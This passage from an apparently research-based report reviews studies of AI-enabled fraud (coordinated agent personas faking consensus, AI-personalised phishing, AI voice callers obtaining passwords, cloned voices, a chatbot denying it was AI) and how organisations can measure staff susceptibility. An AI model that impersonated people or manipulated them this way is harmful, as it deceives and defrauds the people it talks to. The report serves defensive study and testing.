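Chen and colleagues interpret this as a protective instinct that gives way under pressure to conform. That may be right, but the group with 18 agents contained only six people. Participants also made their guesses after the game, so they may have decided that the descriptions they disliked must have come from a machine. And because the aim was to match one's partner, adopting the most common description was a sensible way to play, so it is little evidence of whether people would come to believe a false claim.

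The experiment does suggest why consistency helps a group of AI agents. In groups where a third of the players were agents, Chen and colleagues instructed some agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. These groups agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions. Agents that ran on a weaker model and could not keep their descriptions consistent from round to round had less influence.

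The proportions are less extreme than they look. If an employee is in a chat with three fake colleagues, 75% of the group is artificial. The employee meets no other real people in that chat, or on a staged call like the one at Arup, whereas Chen and colleagues' players did meet other real people.

### When agreement sounds scripted

Agreement among agents can also put people off. In Lee and Lee's experiment, some participants who faced three agents that opposed them throughout complained that the agents repeated themselves. One thought the conversation looked coordinated and asked, "why is no one raising a counterpoint?" The shorter paper describes participants who concluded that the agents were coordinating to pressure them and became more attached to their original view. In Salomons and colleagues' study, one participant felt manipulated and deliberately went against the robots once or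 twice.

Participants seem to have judged the agents partly by whether they looked independent. Some dismissed agents that always supported them as "yes-men" and took the lone opponent more seriously, especially if it gave details they could check. When supporters changed sides, some participants assumed new evidence had come up, while others found the change too sudden and became suspicious.

These remarks need some caution, because one participant in the group with three constant opponents said that the agents had agreed with them from the beginning, although the design required all three to disagree. Participants also trusted the agents more when only one opposed them, which Lee and Lee interpret as a sign that participants valued dissent. But that rating averaged all three agents, two of which took the participant's side, so the higher trust may simply reflect that people like being agreed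 with.

Distrust did not reliably protect people either. They trusted the unanimous agents least, yet those agents shifted opinions on factual claims the most. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with single chatbots. People trusted a chatbot less when it always opposed them, but they changed their opinions more in the discussion that followed.

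An organisation should not rely on staff to notice that a group sounds scripted, because an attacker can rewrite the messages to remove the repetition. The attacker could also give the personas the roles that Lee and Lee recommend for agents in legitimate systems, where one cites numbers, another gives examples and another raises an objection before agreeing.

Varied wording cannot change where a claim came from. Lee and Lee warn of "trust laundering", in which one agent introduces a plausible but false source and the others cite it until the repetition looks like confirmation. This could happen by accident in a company whose staff consult several AI assistants built on the same model or connected to the same documents. Lee and Lee propose that multi-agent systems show when agents share sources and require agents to have outside evidence before they change position. Nobody has yet tested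 whether these measures make people less likely to follow a false consensus, but showing shared sources at least gives staff the information they need to count sources correctly.

### Fake majorities in public discussion

The same technique can target the public instead of one employee. In a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms of coordinated AI agents could make a view appear to have spread spontaneously through many separate communities. This would fake the independence of the view's supporters as well as their number. The article is a forecast by researchers from several fields and includes no experiment on whether people would be deceived.

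The closest thing to a field test took place on Reddit, where University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts for several months on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The accounts pretended to be people, and some claimed personal experiences, including one that posed as a survivor of sexual assault. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

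Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to take part. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. As Lee and Lee note, the researchers withdrew the study after the backlash, so the results never went through normal publication.

The draft's figures provide little evidence about fake majorities because they measure the success of individual comments. Nobody tested whether several accounts that backed one another up did better than one. The human comparison included quick, low-effort replies, and ChangeMyView users come to the forum to hear opposing arguments. Still, people in this test thought they were talking to other people, unlike those in most of the laboratory experiments.

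Better evidence on fabricated approval comes from experiments without AI. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news site one fake upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote such a comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it. One fake supporter at the start can therefore attract real ones, which makes the majority partly real and harder to expose.

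*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 10,000 people in Britain chose between five equally priced products on a copy of a shopping site. Those who saw fake positive reviews for the worst product chose it more often. Akesson and colleagues estimated the loss at about 12 cents per dollar spent, and found that teaching people about fake reviews beforehand reduced it by 44%. The effect was smaller among people who already distrusted reviews.

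For an organisation, this matters most when staff use public opinion to check something. If an employee looks up an unfamiliar supplier and finds a page of good reviews, the fraudsters may have produced all of them. Song and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how many bots each operator can run and look for accounts that work together, instead of judging each post separately. A company cannot do that across the internet, but it can decide never to accept reviews and comments as confirmation of a supplier's identity.

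### The effect of believing the agents are people

Most participants in these laboratory experiments knew that the agents or robots were artificial, whereas fraud victims believe they are dealing with colleagues, lawyers or customers. This difference is the largest gap in the evidence, and it could distort the results in either direction.

A group of AI agents disguised as people probably has more influence than a group known to be AI. In Brandstetter and colleagues' experiment, participants followed human actors but not robots that gave the same wrong answers. Players in Chen and colleagues' study were generally less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI. Someone who knows that five agents may share one source also has a reason to discount their agreement, which a victim who sees five separate colleagues lacks. That victim may also worry that a colleague will hold a refusal against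 them later, so normative influence should be stronger too.

The laboratory participants had almost nothing to lose by moving a slider, picking a card or saying they would like to eat better. None of these experiments measured how often people comply with requests for something like a payment or a password, and an employee may think much harder before doing something that could get her fired. The experiments on eyewitness memory showed that higher stakes can make people rely on others more or less, depending on how hard the question is.

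An experiment could separate these effects by giving all participants the same conversation with the same AI agents. Researchers would tell half of them that the agents were AI, let the other half believe they were employees, and then ask everyone to approve a payment in a simulated office. This would require deception, but Asch also deceived his subjects and explained the purpose afterwards. If participants consented to take part in research and received a proper explanation at the end, the experiment would avoid the main objections to the Reddit test.

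## How people respond to AI-written messages and cloned voices

Studies of a single AI impostor often hide the AI from participants, unlike most of the experiments on groups of agents, which makes them closer to real fraud. They suggest that AI helps written fraud mainly by reducing the effort needed to give each target personal attention, and voice fraud mainly by making a familiar voice very weak proof of identity.

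### AI-written phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. Each person received one of four kinds of email:

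| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, but it wrote a separate email for each person, using public information about them, while the experts wrote one email about research posts and sent it to their whole group. With about 25 people per group, the true gap between the AI and the experts could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction, though the advantage over spam is much clearer.

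Two years later, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger test, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. The employees knew that a phishing exercise would take place in the coming weeks.

| Email | Number delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
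| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The generic AI email did no better than the human one, so fluent writing alone gave AI no advantage. Personalisation raised the click rate, but by less than the reported near-tripling suggests, because only people with public information online received personalised emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and about 6% of them clicked. AI personalisation therefore raised the rate among comparable people from about 6% to 10%.

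The gain from personalisation almost disappeared among the people with the most information online, of whom 6.3% clicked on a personalised email and about 5.5% on a generic one. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. So a long public profile did not make someone an easier target, at least for these models.

Given the same information, the researcher who wrote emails by hand did much better than the AI. Even allowing for the small sample, the true click rate for the handwritten emails was probably between 17% and 34%. Heiding's experts did not tailor their email to individuals, which may explain why the AI tied with them in the earlier study. Czybik and colleagues used small models that they could run on their own computers, so their 10% is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could achieve.

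AI's main advantage is cost. The researcher spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. A fraudster targeting a particular finance director may still prefer to write by hand, but one who can target any employee has little reason to.

The setting and subject of an email can matter more than whether AI wrote it. Czybik and colleagues cite a study of 36,699 recipients by Weinz and colleagues, in which AI-written phishing reached click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2017, in which Goel and colleagues sent eight different emails to 7,225 students. The email that threatened their course registration got 37% to click, compared with an average of 13% across all eight.

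Personal details probably work by making an email seem less suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples. Seven of the ten AI emails they found most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. These results are ratings rather than clicks, and none of these studies measured whether anyone would have gone on from a click to enter a password or make a payment.

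### Phone calls and chats with a hidden AI

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and answer three live phone calls each. The participants did not know that AI made all the calls. One of the three callers wanted sensitive information and posed as IT support asking for a password, human resources asking for a social security number, or the head of a partner company asking for the chief executive's direct number.

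The researchers ran the experiment with four groups of 60 and gave each group a more explicit warning than the last:

| What participants heard beforehand | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
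| A stronger reminder, and news that fraudsters had already attacked the company by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Warnings cut disclosure by more than half. Concrete examples seem to have helped, while the small further drop in the last group could be due to chance. But the warnings came just before the calls, when they were easiest to remember, and a third of the most strongly warned group still gave the information away. Participants were also protecting made-up data for a fictional employer, so the rates may not apply to real offices.

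Across the four groups, 35 of the 80 people asked for a password gave it. The experiment shows that an AI caller can obtain a secret without human help, at an estimated cost of 39 cents per call. It had no human callers, so it cannot show whether AI is better or worse at this than a person.

Of the 116 people who did not give away the information, 48 said they lacked the authority, and offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address. They did this without refusing outright or accusing the caller of anything, and the AI caller then hung up. A more persistent caller might stay on the line, but this response suits an employee who dreads confrontation, because she can use it without deciding whether the caller is a fraud.

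After the calls, the researchers revealed that the callers were AI. 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges, and the other 43 had not. So at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed the information said they had recognised the AI, even if all 43 disclosed it. Some of them probably realised only after being told, or on a later call. But people who notice an artificial voice may not suspect fraud, especially now that legitimate businesses also use automated callers.

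*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared AI and human deception over a week. Its 22 participants exchanged messages with two strangers, without knowing that one was an AI. Both strangers used trust-building tactics from romance scams, then asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten people (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%). However, the human partners recommended a different app, and they were university recruits with six hours of training, so an experienced fraudster might have done better.

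The same researchers interviewed 34 people who had worked inside scam operations, all of whom reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Senior staff still took over when it was time to get the money.

### Recognising cloned voices and fake faces

A familiar voice becomes weaker evidence as imitation gets easier, as argued in the first section. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) provides figures for estimating how much weaker. The researchers played 304 listeners pairs of short clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some of the voices might be AI-generated.

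| Pair of clips | How often the median listener said "same person" |
|---|---|
| The same real person twice | 100% |
| A real person and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Two real people with similar voices | 11% |

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that a request is genuine, and then hears what sounds like the right voice. If the only alternative is a human impostor with a similar voice, the likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 11, or about 9, and the chance rises to 69%. If the alternative is a clone, the ratio is 100 ÷ 83, or about 1.2, and the chance rises only to 23%. These are rough estimates because the listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and an employee who speaks to her manager every day may notice more.

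Barrington and colleagues told another 300 listeners that some voices were AI-generated and asked them to identify which ones. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips, which is mildly encouraging because fraudulent calls usually last longer than a few seconds.

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers covering 86,155 people and found an overall accuracy of about 55%. Accuracy was highest for audio, at 62%. *As good as chance*, an earlier version of the same review, gives a plausible range for audio of 38% to 83%, so the average is a poor guide to how well people will judge a particular voice.

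Recent voice clones seem harder to detect. In an experiment reported in Lavan and colleagues' *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could not reliably tell clones from real recordings. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 1,768 people judged voices in an online game. Players recognised real voices as real only 64% of the time, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021. They caught 71% of the fakes, only slightly fewer than in 2021, but just 61% of those made with commercial services. Müller and Choong interpret the drop for real voices as growing distrust of genuine speech, though some of the genuine recordings were also new, which may explain part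 of it.

Practice, with the right answer shown after every clip, raised the players' accuracy slightly, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

Advice to listen for hesitation or emotion may backfire. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 recorded openings of scam calls to 22 listeners, who classified only 37.5% correctly, often with some confidence. Many relied on pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for the AI and human voices. The test used only two AI voices and two human readers, and the readers may well have sounded false when reading scripted hesitations, so the accuracy figure is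 weak evidence about other voices.

Fake faces are also hard to recognise. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people could not tell AI-generated portraits from real photographs at all. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) report in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* that accuracy reached only 62%, even in experiments designed to improve detection of fake faces. People did better with video in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), correctly judging 72% of the fake clips and 79% of the real ones. But they were just as confident about the fakes as about the real clips, so an employee who feels sure about a face on a call has little reason to trust that feeling.

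### Why people do worse at work than in these tests

Telling people in a test to expect fake voices makes them suspicious, which a fraudster tries to avoid. They only have to judge the clips, they know that many are fake, and they lose nothing by calling a real voice artificial. An employee on a call is thinking about the request, and has almost always been right to assume that the person speaking is who they seem to be.

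In the week of chats described in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, participants identified the AI far more reliably after being told that there was one. Some had briefly suspected that their AI partner was not human, but nearly all of them dropped the idea. One asked directly and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. An announced test would have recorded 91% accuracy, even though nearly half the participants had done what the AI asked in the same conversations. Choosing between two partners is easier than judging one caller, but the participants had apparently seen the clues before they were told.

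People cannot realistically stay suspicious all the time. Suppose one in every 1,000 calls to an accounts department uses a cloned voice, and staff judge every call as well as Müller and Choong's players did. In 1,000 calls, they would probably catch the fake but wrongly flag about 360 genuine callers. No department could work that way, so staff would soon go back to trusting voices.

Employees have some advantages over listeners in a laboratory. They may know the real person's habits, and they can ask questions, as the Ferrari executive did. But suspicion does not always protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people complied with scam calls despite voicing doubts.

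### Labelling messages as AI-made

A label can tell people that AI wrote a message when they cannot recognise this themselves, but it may not make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed people messages about public policies that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 95% of the people who saw one believed it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

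Other studies have found different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI than from a human, especially a human expert. In another, people preferred vaccine messages attributed to health authorities to those labelled as AI-written. The review also cites work in which disclosing AI authorship had little effect on messages tailored to the reader's personality. A possible explanation is that an AI label matters most when it replaces a respected source, so part of its effect would come from removing an authority cue.

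Labels that disclose AI authorship can do little against fraud. Criminals will not add them, even where the law requires it. An employee needs to know who sent a request, and an accurate label would not help her establish that, because a real finance director may also use AI to write her emails.

### Facts, authority and quick decisions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes research in which AI systems discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The researchers randomly varied the AI's persuasion strategy and counted the factual claims it made. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more, and supplying information worked better than several psychological techniques. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. These findings seem to challenge the idea that political persuasion depends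 mostly on cues such as authority.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed opinions more than expert human persuaders did, and that the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for much of the difference. Humans who made more claims were also more persuasive. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, so part of the effect may come from something that accompanies an answer full of claims, such as clarity or apparent expertise. A long list of claims can itself act as an authority cue if the reader doesn't check them. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate, so a checkable claim may still be false.

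These findings are compatible with the evidence on authority because changing someone's opinion is a different task from getting them to act quickly. A person who opposes a policy needs reasons to think otherwise, but an accounts clerk already believes she should pay what the finance director asks her to. A fraudster only has to convince her that the request comes from the director, and a voice or a title may do that in seconds.

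The phone experiment fits this explanation. Successful attacks lasted about 92 seconds on average, and failed ones about 127. Resisting a caller takes time, so the successful calls did not necessarily work because they were short. But the callers evidently did not need many arguments to obtain a password.

In a political discussion, the AI uses personal details to choose an argument that might suit the listener, whereas in a phishing email, details such as the recipient's current project or a colleague's name make the sender seem to have a genuine reason to write. This difference may be why personalisation added little to political persuasion but raised the click rate at the German university.

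Some frauds need both a quick cue and a longer argument. In the alleged $129 million scheme, the chief executive's name was the cue, and the supposed lawyer argued for secrecy. An AI that can answer every question plausibly would be well suited to the lawyer's role. Someone who enjoys asking hard questions could come away more convinced after hearing 20 consistent details about the deal, even though they all came from one source.

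## How to measure susceptibility in an organisation

Organisations usually measure susceptibility by sending staff a fake phishing email and counting how many click the link. The click rate would reveal little about susceptibility to the alleged $129 million scheme, in which employees had to take calls, keep a secret and authorise a transfer. Asking staff how they would behave is even worse, as the Dutch survey showed. A useful test measures the action that would cause the loss, or something close to it, and compares groups that differ in only one respect.

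### Choosing what to count

| Outcome | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Whether the employee opens the link | Clicking may be idle curiosity, and email security software also opens links |
| Disclosure | Whether she gives a password or other secret | Some people enter false details |
| Payment step | Whether she replies, prepares the payment or authorises it | The test needs a dummy account and the finance department's help |
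| Report | Whether and when she alerts the security team | Someone who reports everything scores perfectly |
| Call-back | Whether she confirms the request on a number held beforehand | A call to a number in the message should not count |

Click rates are a poor guide to how many employees would authorise a fraudulent payment, partly because the share of clickers who go further varies so much. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. They clicked on 5.7% of the simulated phishing emails and took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, on 4.1%. At the university studied in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, staff clicked on 12.5% of emails but submitted passwords in only 3% of cases where the test included a request for them. Even the rates of these riskier actions don't predict how many people would authorise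 a payment, which takes several deliberate steps.

Compliance can depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson had callers pose as campus offices and ask 186 students for personal details. Of the 44 students asked for an email address, 33 gave it, but only one of the 58 asked for a social security number did.

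Researchers also need to decide in advance which outcome to count, because a single test can produce several rates. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, made automated calls to 3,000 staff telephone numbers at an American university and asked for the last four digits of a social security number. In response, 148 people (4.9%) gave at least one digit. Excluding the 37 who then said the call had not convinced them lowers the rate to 3.7%. Only 35 people (1.2%) said explicitly that the call had convinced them.

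*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks. That is an improvement, but an organisation worried about payment fraud should test payments. It can set up a fictitious supplier and an account that no money can leave, then record how far each payment request gets.

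Employees and the organisation's processes should be scored separately. At the New York investment bank, the employee authorised the transfer but the back office stopped it, so in a test the employee would have failed even though the bank would have passed. A low compliance rate among individuals can also still mean a high risk for the organisation. If 4% of employees would comply and a fraudster approaches 50 of them separately, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

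### Rating the difficulty of the lure

A click rate means little unless you know how convincing the lure was. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports failure rates from 1.8% to 30.8% across ten lures in a trial at UC San Diego Health.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to spot. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains it in full. The tester first counts every instance of a cue that might give the email away. There are 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, a disguised link and a generic greeting.

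Next, the tester rates how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. This involves giving five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

*premise alignment = workplace process + relevance to the job + fit with current events + worry about not clicking − earlier training or warnings*

A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The two parts together give the difficulty of detecting the email:

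| Cues in the email | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| 9–14 | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
| 15 or more | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

A tester might score an overdue-invoice email with six cues, sent to accounts staff near the end of a quarter, as 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 20, which makes it very difficult to detect. For engineers, the same email might score 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2, which makes it only moderately difficult.

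The scale subtracts points for training, so it can rate the same email as easier after staff have taken a course. Anyone using the scale to judge that course should keep the training score constant, or the change in difficulty rating will hide part of the course's effect.

The scale also counts posing as a supervisor as a cue, so adding an authority cue moves the rating slightly towards easier to detect, although Raywood-Burke and colleagues found that authority could greatly raise compliance. A carefully written AI email may have very few cues, and then the scale cannot separate a medium fit from a strong one. The scale is still useful for choosing lures of roughly equal difficulty, but the best measure of a lure's difficulty is how many untrained people fall for it.

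### How a programme can appear to succeed

Suppose a company sends a hard lure in January, trains its staff, and sends an easier one in December. These invented figures show what could happen:

| Group | January, hard lure | December, easier lure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 20% clicked | 7.5% clicked |
| Untrained control group | 20% clicked | 8% clicked |

A report on the trained staff alone would show a drop in clicks of more than 60%. The control group shows that nearly all of the drop came from using a lure that was easier to spot, and that training accounts for half a percentage point at most. The company can also reduce this problem by sending the lures in a random order for each person, as Lain and colleagues did with their first six emails.

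Embedded training also looks more effective than it is because only the people who fail a simulation receive it. In the university data, 20% of employees who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next. A company that followed only those people would see the click rate fall from 100% to 20% and might credit the training, even though many of them would have ignored the next email anyway. Whether someone clicks depends partly on the lure and on how busy they are that day.

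Comparing employees who clicked and saw the lesson with everyone else causes the opposite error, because the clickers were probably more susceptible to begin with. Only 9% of employees who had not clicked on one email clicked on the next, which could make it seem that the lesson had made the clickers worse. To avoid both errors, the company can randomly choose which employees will see the lesson if they click, and show the others an ordinary error page.

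### Assigning people and teams

Random assignment makes the trained and untrained groups similar on average, including in ways nobody measured. The untrained group can take the training after the test ends.

Employees who talk to each other complicate the measurement. During Tu and colleagues' test, the journalism school noticed the calls within three hours and later warned its whole staff by email. The warning was good security, but people called after it were no longer taking the same test as those called before. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long simulation that randomly divided employees into 30 groups, partly to make such warnings less likely.

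If a test of training splits a team between the trained and untrained groups, trained employees may pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues, which would make the training seem less effective than it was. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other avoids most of this, but the test then needs more people because members of a team tend to behave alike.

Departures and exclusions can also distort a result. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends publishing a diagram showing how many people the researchers assigned, reached, followed up and analysed. Readers can then see whether, for instance, a department with embarrassing results dropped out of the analysis.

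### How many people a test needs

Suppose 10% of untrained staff comply and the company hopes that training will reduce this to 8%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The approximate number needed is:

*people in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and risk. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would need 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people in each group. A fall from 10% to 5% would need only about 430 in each, and a fall from 10% to 9% about 13,500.

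Assigning teams instead of individuals multiplies the required group size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the team size and r is the correlation between teammates' responses. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the company would need about 4,650 people in each group instead of 3,200.

Most organisations are too small to measure a small improvement in susceptibility. In a firm with 200 employees, a fall in the click rate from 10% to 8% could easily be chance. Such a firm would do better to test whether its payment checks work. Even if the checks stop all of 20 independent test payments, though, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

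### Separating authority from a second voice

Many of the frauds described earlier combined a senior figure with someone who vouched for the request. To find out what each contributes, a researcher can cross the two cues, so that equal random groups receive the request with neither, with one or with both. These results are invented:

| | Nobody vouches | A second person vouches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sender | 4% comply | 6% comply |
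| Senior sender | 8% comply | 16% comply |

The second person adds two percentage points when the sender is ordinary and eight when the sender is senior. The interaction is the difference between those effects, six points. If the cues simply added up, 10% would comply with both, rather than 16%, so in this example vouching is especially dangerous when the sender is senior. An interaction near zero would mean that vouching adds about the same whoever sends the request, and a negative one would mean that each cue partly replaces the other.

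The second person should add only their agreement. If they also supply new facts or send an extra reminder, the researcher can't tell which of these raised compliance. In the groups where nobody vouches for the request, the original sender should therefore give the same facts and send a follow-up at the same time as the second person's message in the other groups.

Detecting an interaction between the cues takes a large sample. With the rates in the table, the test would need about 660 people in each of the four groups. If 12% of people complied when both cues were present, instead of 16%, the interaction would be only two percentage points, and detecting it would take about 5,400 people per group.

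Harris and colleagues' phone study shows why full crossing matters. They used 27 scripts but made only about seven calls with each, and they used only one false identity for some requests. None of the 17 students asked for a driving licence number gave it, but only callers posing as the campus transport office asked for it, and many of the students they reached had no car. The result might reflect the request, the caller's supposed job or both.

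### What published tests cover

Controlled workplace tests of phone fraud are scarce, and no published test seems to have used a deepfake video call or varied the number of apparent colleagues. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, lists staged group calls as a form of social proof and proposes four hypotheses for future research, none of which compares several personas with one.

Tu and colleagues' study is one of the better tests of susceptibility by phone. By its measure, calls claiming to come from the US tax authority tricked 3 of 600 people, while comparable calls about pay from a supposed university office tricked 39 of 600. The apparently internal caller was much more dangerous, though the area code and the story also differed.

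In their summary, Tu and colleagues instead emphasise faked caller ID. But the rate rose only from 7% to 10.3% when they displayed an official-sounding department name on the phone, which could be chance. Each group had 300 people, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,100 per group.

Companies rarely run such tests themselves. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an announcement from a firm that supplied some of the data, quotes Verizon's annual data breach report, whose researchers "struggled to find companies" running voice and text simulations. The median click rate was 2% in phone-based simulations and 1.4% in email ones. Verizon also presents this as a 40% increase, but the gap is only 0.6 percentage points, and a click is an odd measure of susceptibility to a voice call.

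### Consent, trust and imitating executives

Realistic tests of executive impersonation can disrupt the organisation. Lain and colleagues' partner company had planned a simulated fraud in the chief executive's name, but cancelled it after it confused staff. In Tu and colleagues' study, the human resources department refused to let the researchers use its name, so they invented a similar office. The calls were later suspended for about 12 hours while the university's ethics board reviewed complaints.

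Asking employees for consent before each test call would reveal the test, but a general warning need not. Harris and colleagues told their students that a deceptive call would come within three months, and 31% still gave the information requested. Students called in the second month complied about as often as those called in the third. The study had no unwarned group, so it couldn't measure the warning's effect, and the warning may well have reduced compliance. Still, an organisation can announce that it runs tests, explain what it records and promise not to punish anyone without making the results useless.

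Organisations can also limit the data they collect. Tu and colleagues recorded that someone had pressed a key but not which one, and Lain and colleagues' partner company did not store the passwords people entered. Organisations should debrief people soon after the test, including those who refused, because they may otherwise keep worrying that the attack was real. Tu and colleagues used the same call to debrief people who entered digits. Lain and colleagues' partner company did not debrief staff, though employees in the training group who failed learned that the email was a test.

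A lure can also do harm through what it promises. In June 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services apologised for a test that offered staff an extra paid day off. According to SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026), the nurses' union said its members were already struggling to get time off. Even if a criminal would use the same lure, an employer has to work with its staff afterwards and can usually learn as much from a different lure of similar difficulty.

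A test that imitates a real executive needs that person's written agreement, particularly if it clones their voice, and the organisation should delete the clone afterwards. An invented lawyer at an invented firm is safer than a real one, because a worried employee might phone the real lawyer. Someone who knows about the test must be able to stop it at any time.

Testing employees without warning is much harder to justify when a staged group pressures them into secrecy. That experiment is better run in a simulated office with dummy accounts, using volunteers who have agreed to some deception. Their compliance rates may not match those of real staff, but random assignment would still show how much a second persona adds to compliance among the volunteers.

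### Reports and the time to the first one

An employee who reports a fraudulent email, rather than just ignoring it, can protect everyone else who received it. In Lain and colleagues' study, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it. On those figures, the chance of at least one report within five minutes is about 57% to 93%, if people report independently.

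An early report helps only if the security team acts on it, so a test should also record how long the team takes to block the message or warn others. It should compare the time to the first report and the team's response time with the time to the first disclosure or payment. In Figueiredo and colleagues' phone experiment, successful calls lasted about 92 seconds on average. A report five minutes after such a call would be too late for the employee who took it but might protect the next one.

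Reports from people who have already been deceived are valuable too, since a bank has a better chance of recovering money if it is told quickly. In Lain and colleagues' study, 6% of the employees who did something dangerous and received no training page reported the email immediately. A test that only records whether each person passed or failed would miss these reports.

Reporting also has drawbacks. Staff across Lain and colleagues' partner company, including some outside the experiment, reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the test, about half of them harmless. Automatic checks left the company's specialists with only about one or two a day to review, but wrongly delaying a genuine payment can be more expensive. A payment test should therefore include some unusual but genuine requests and record how often staff delay them.

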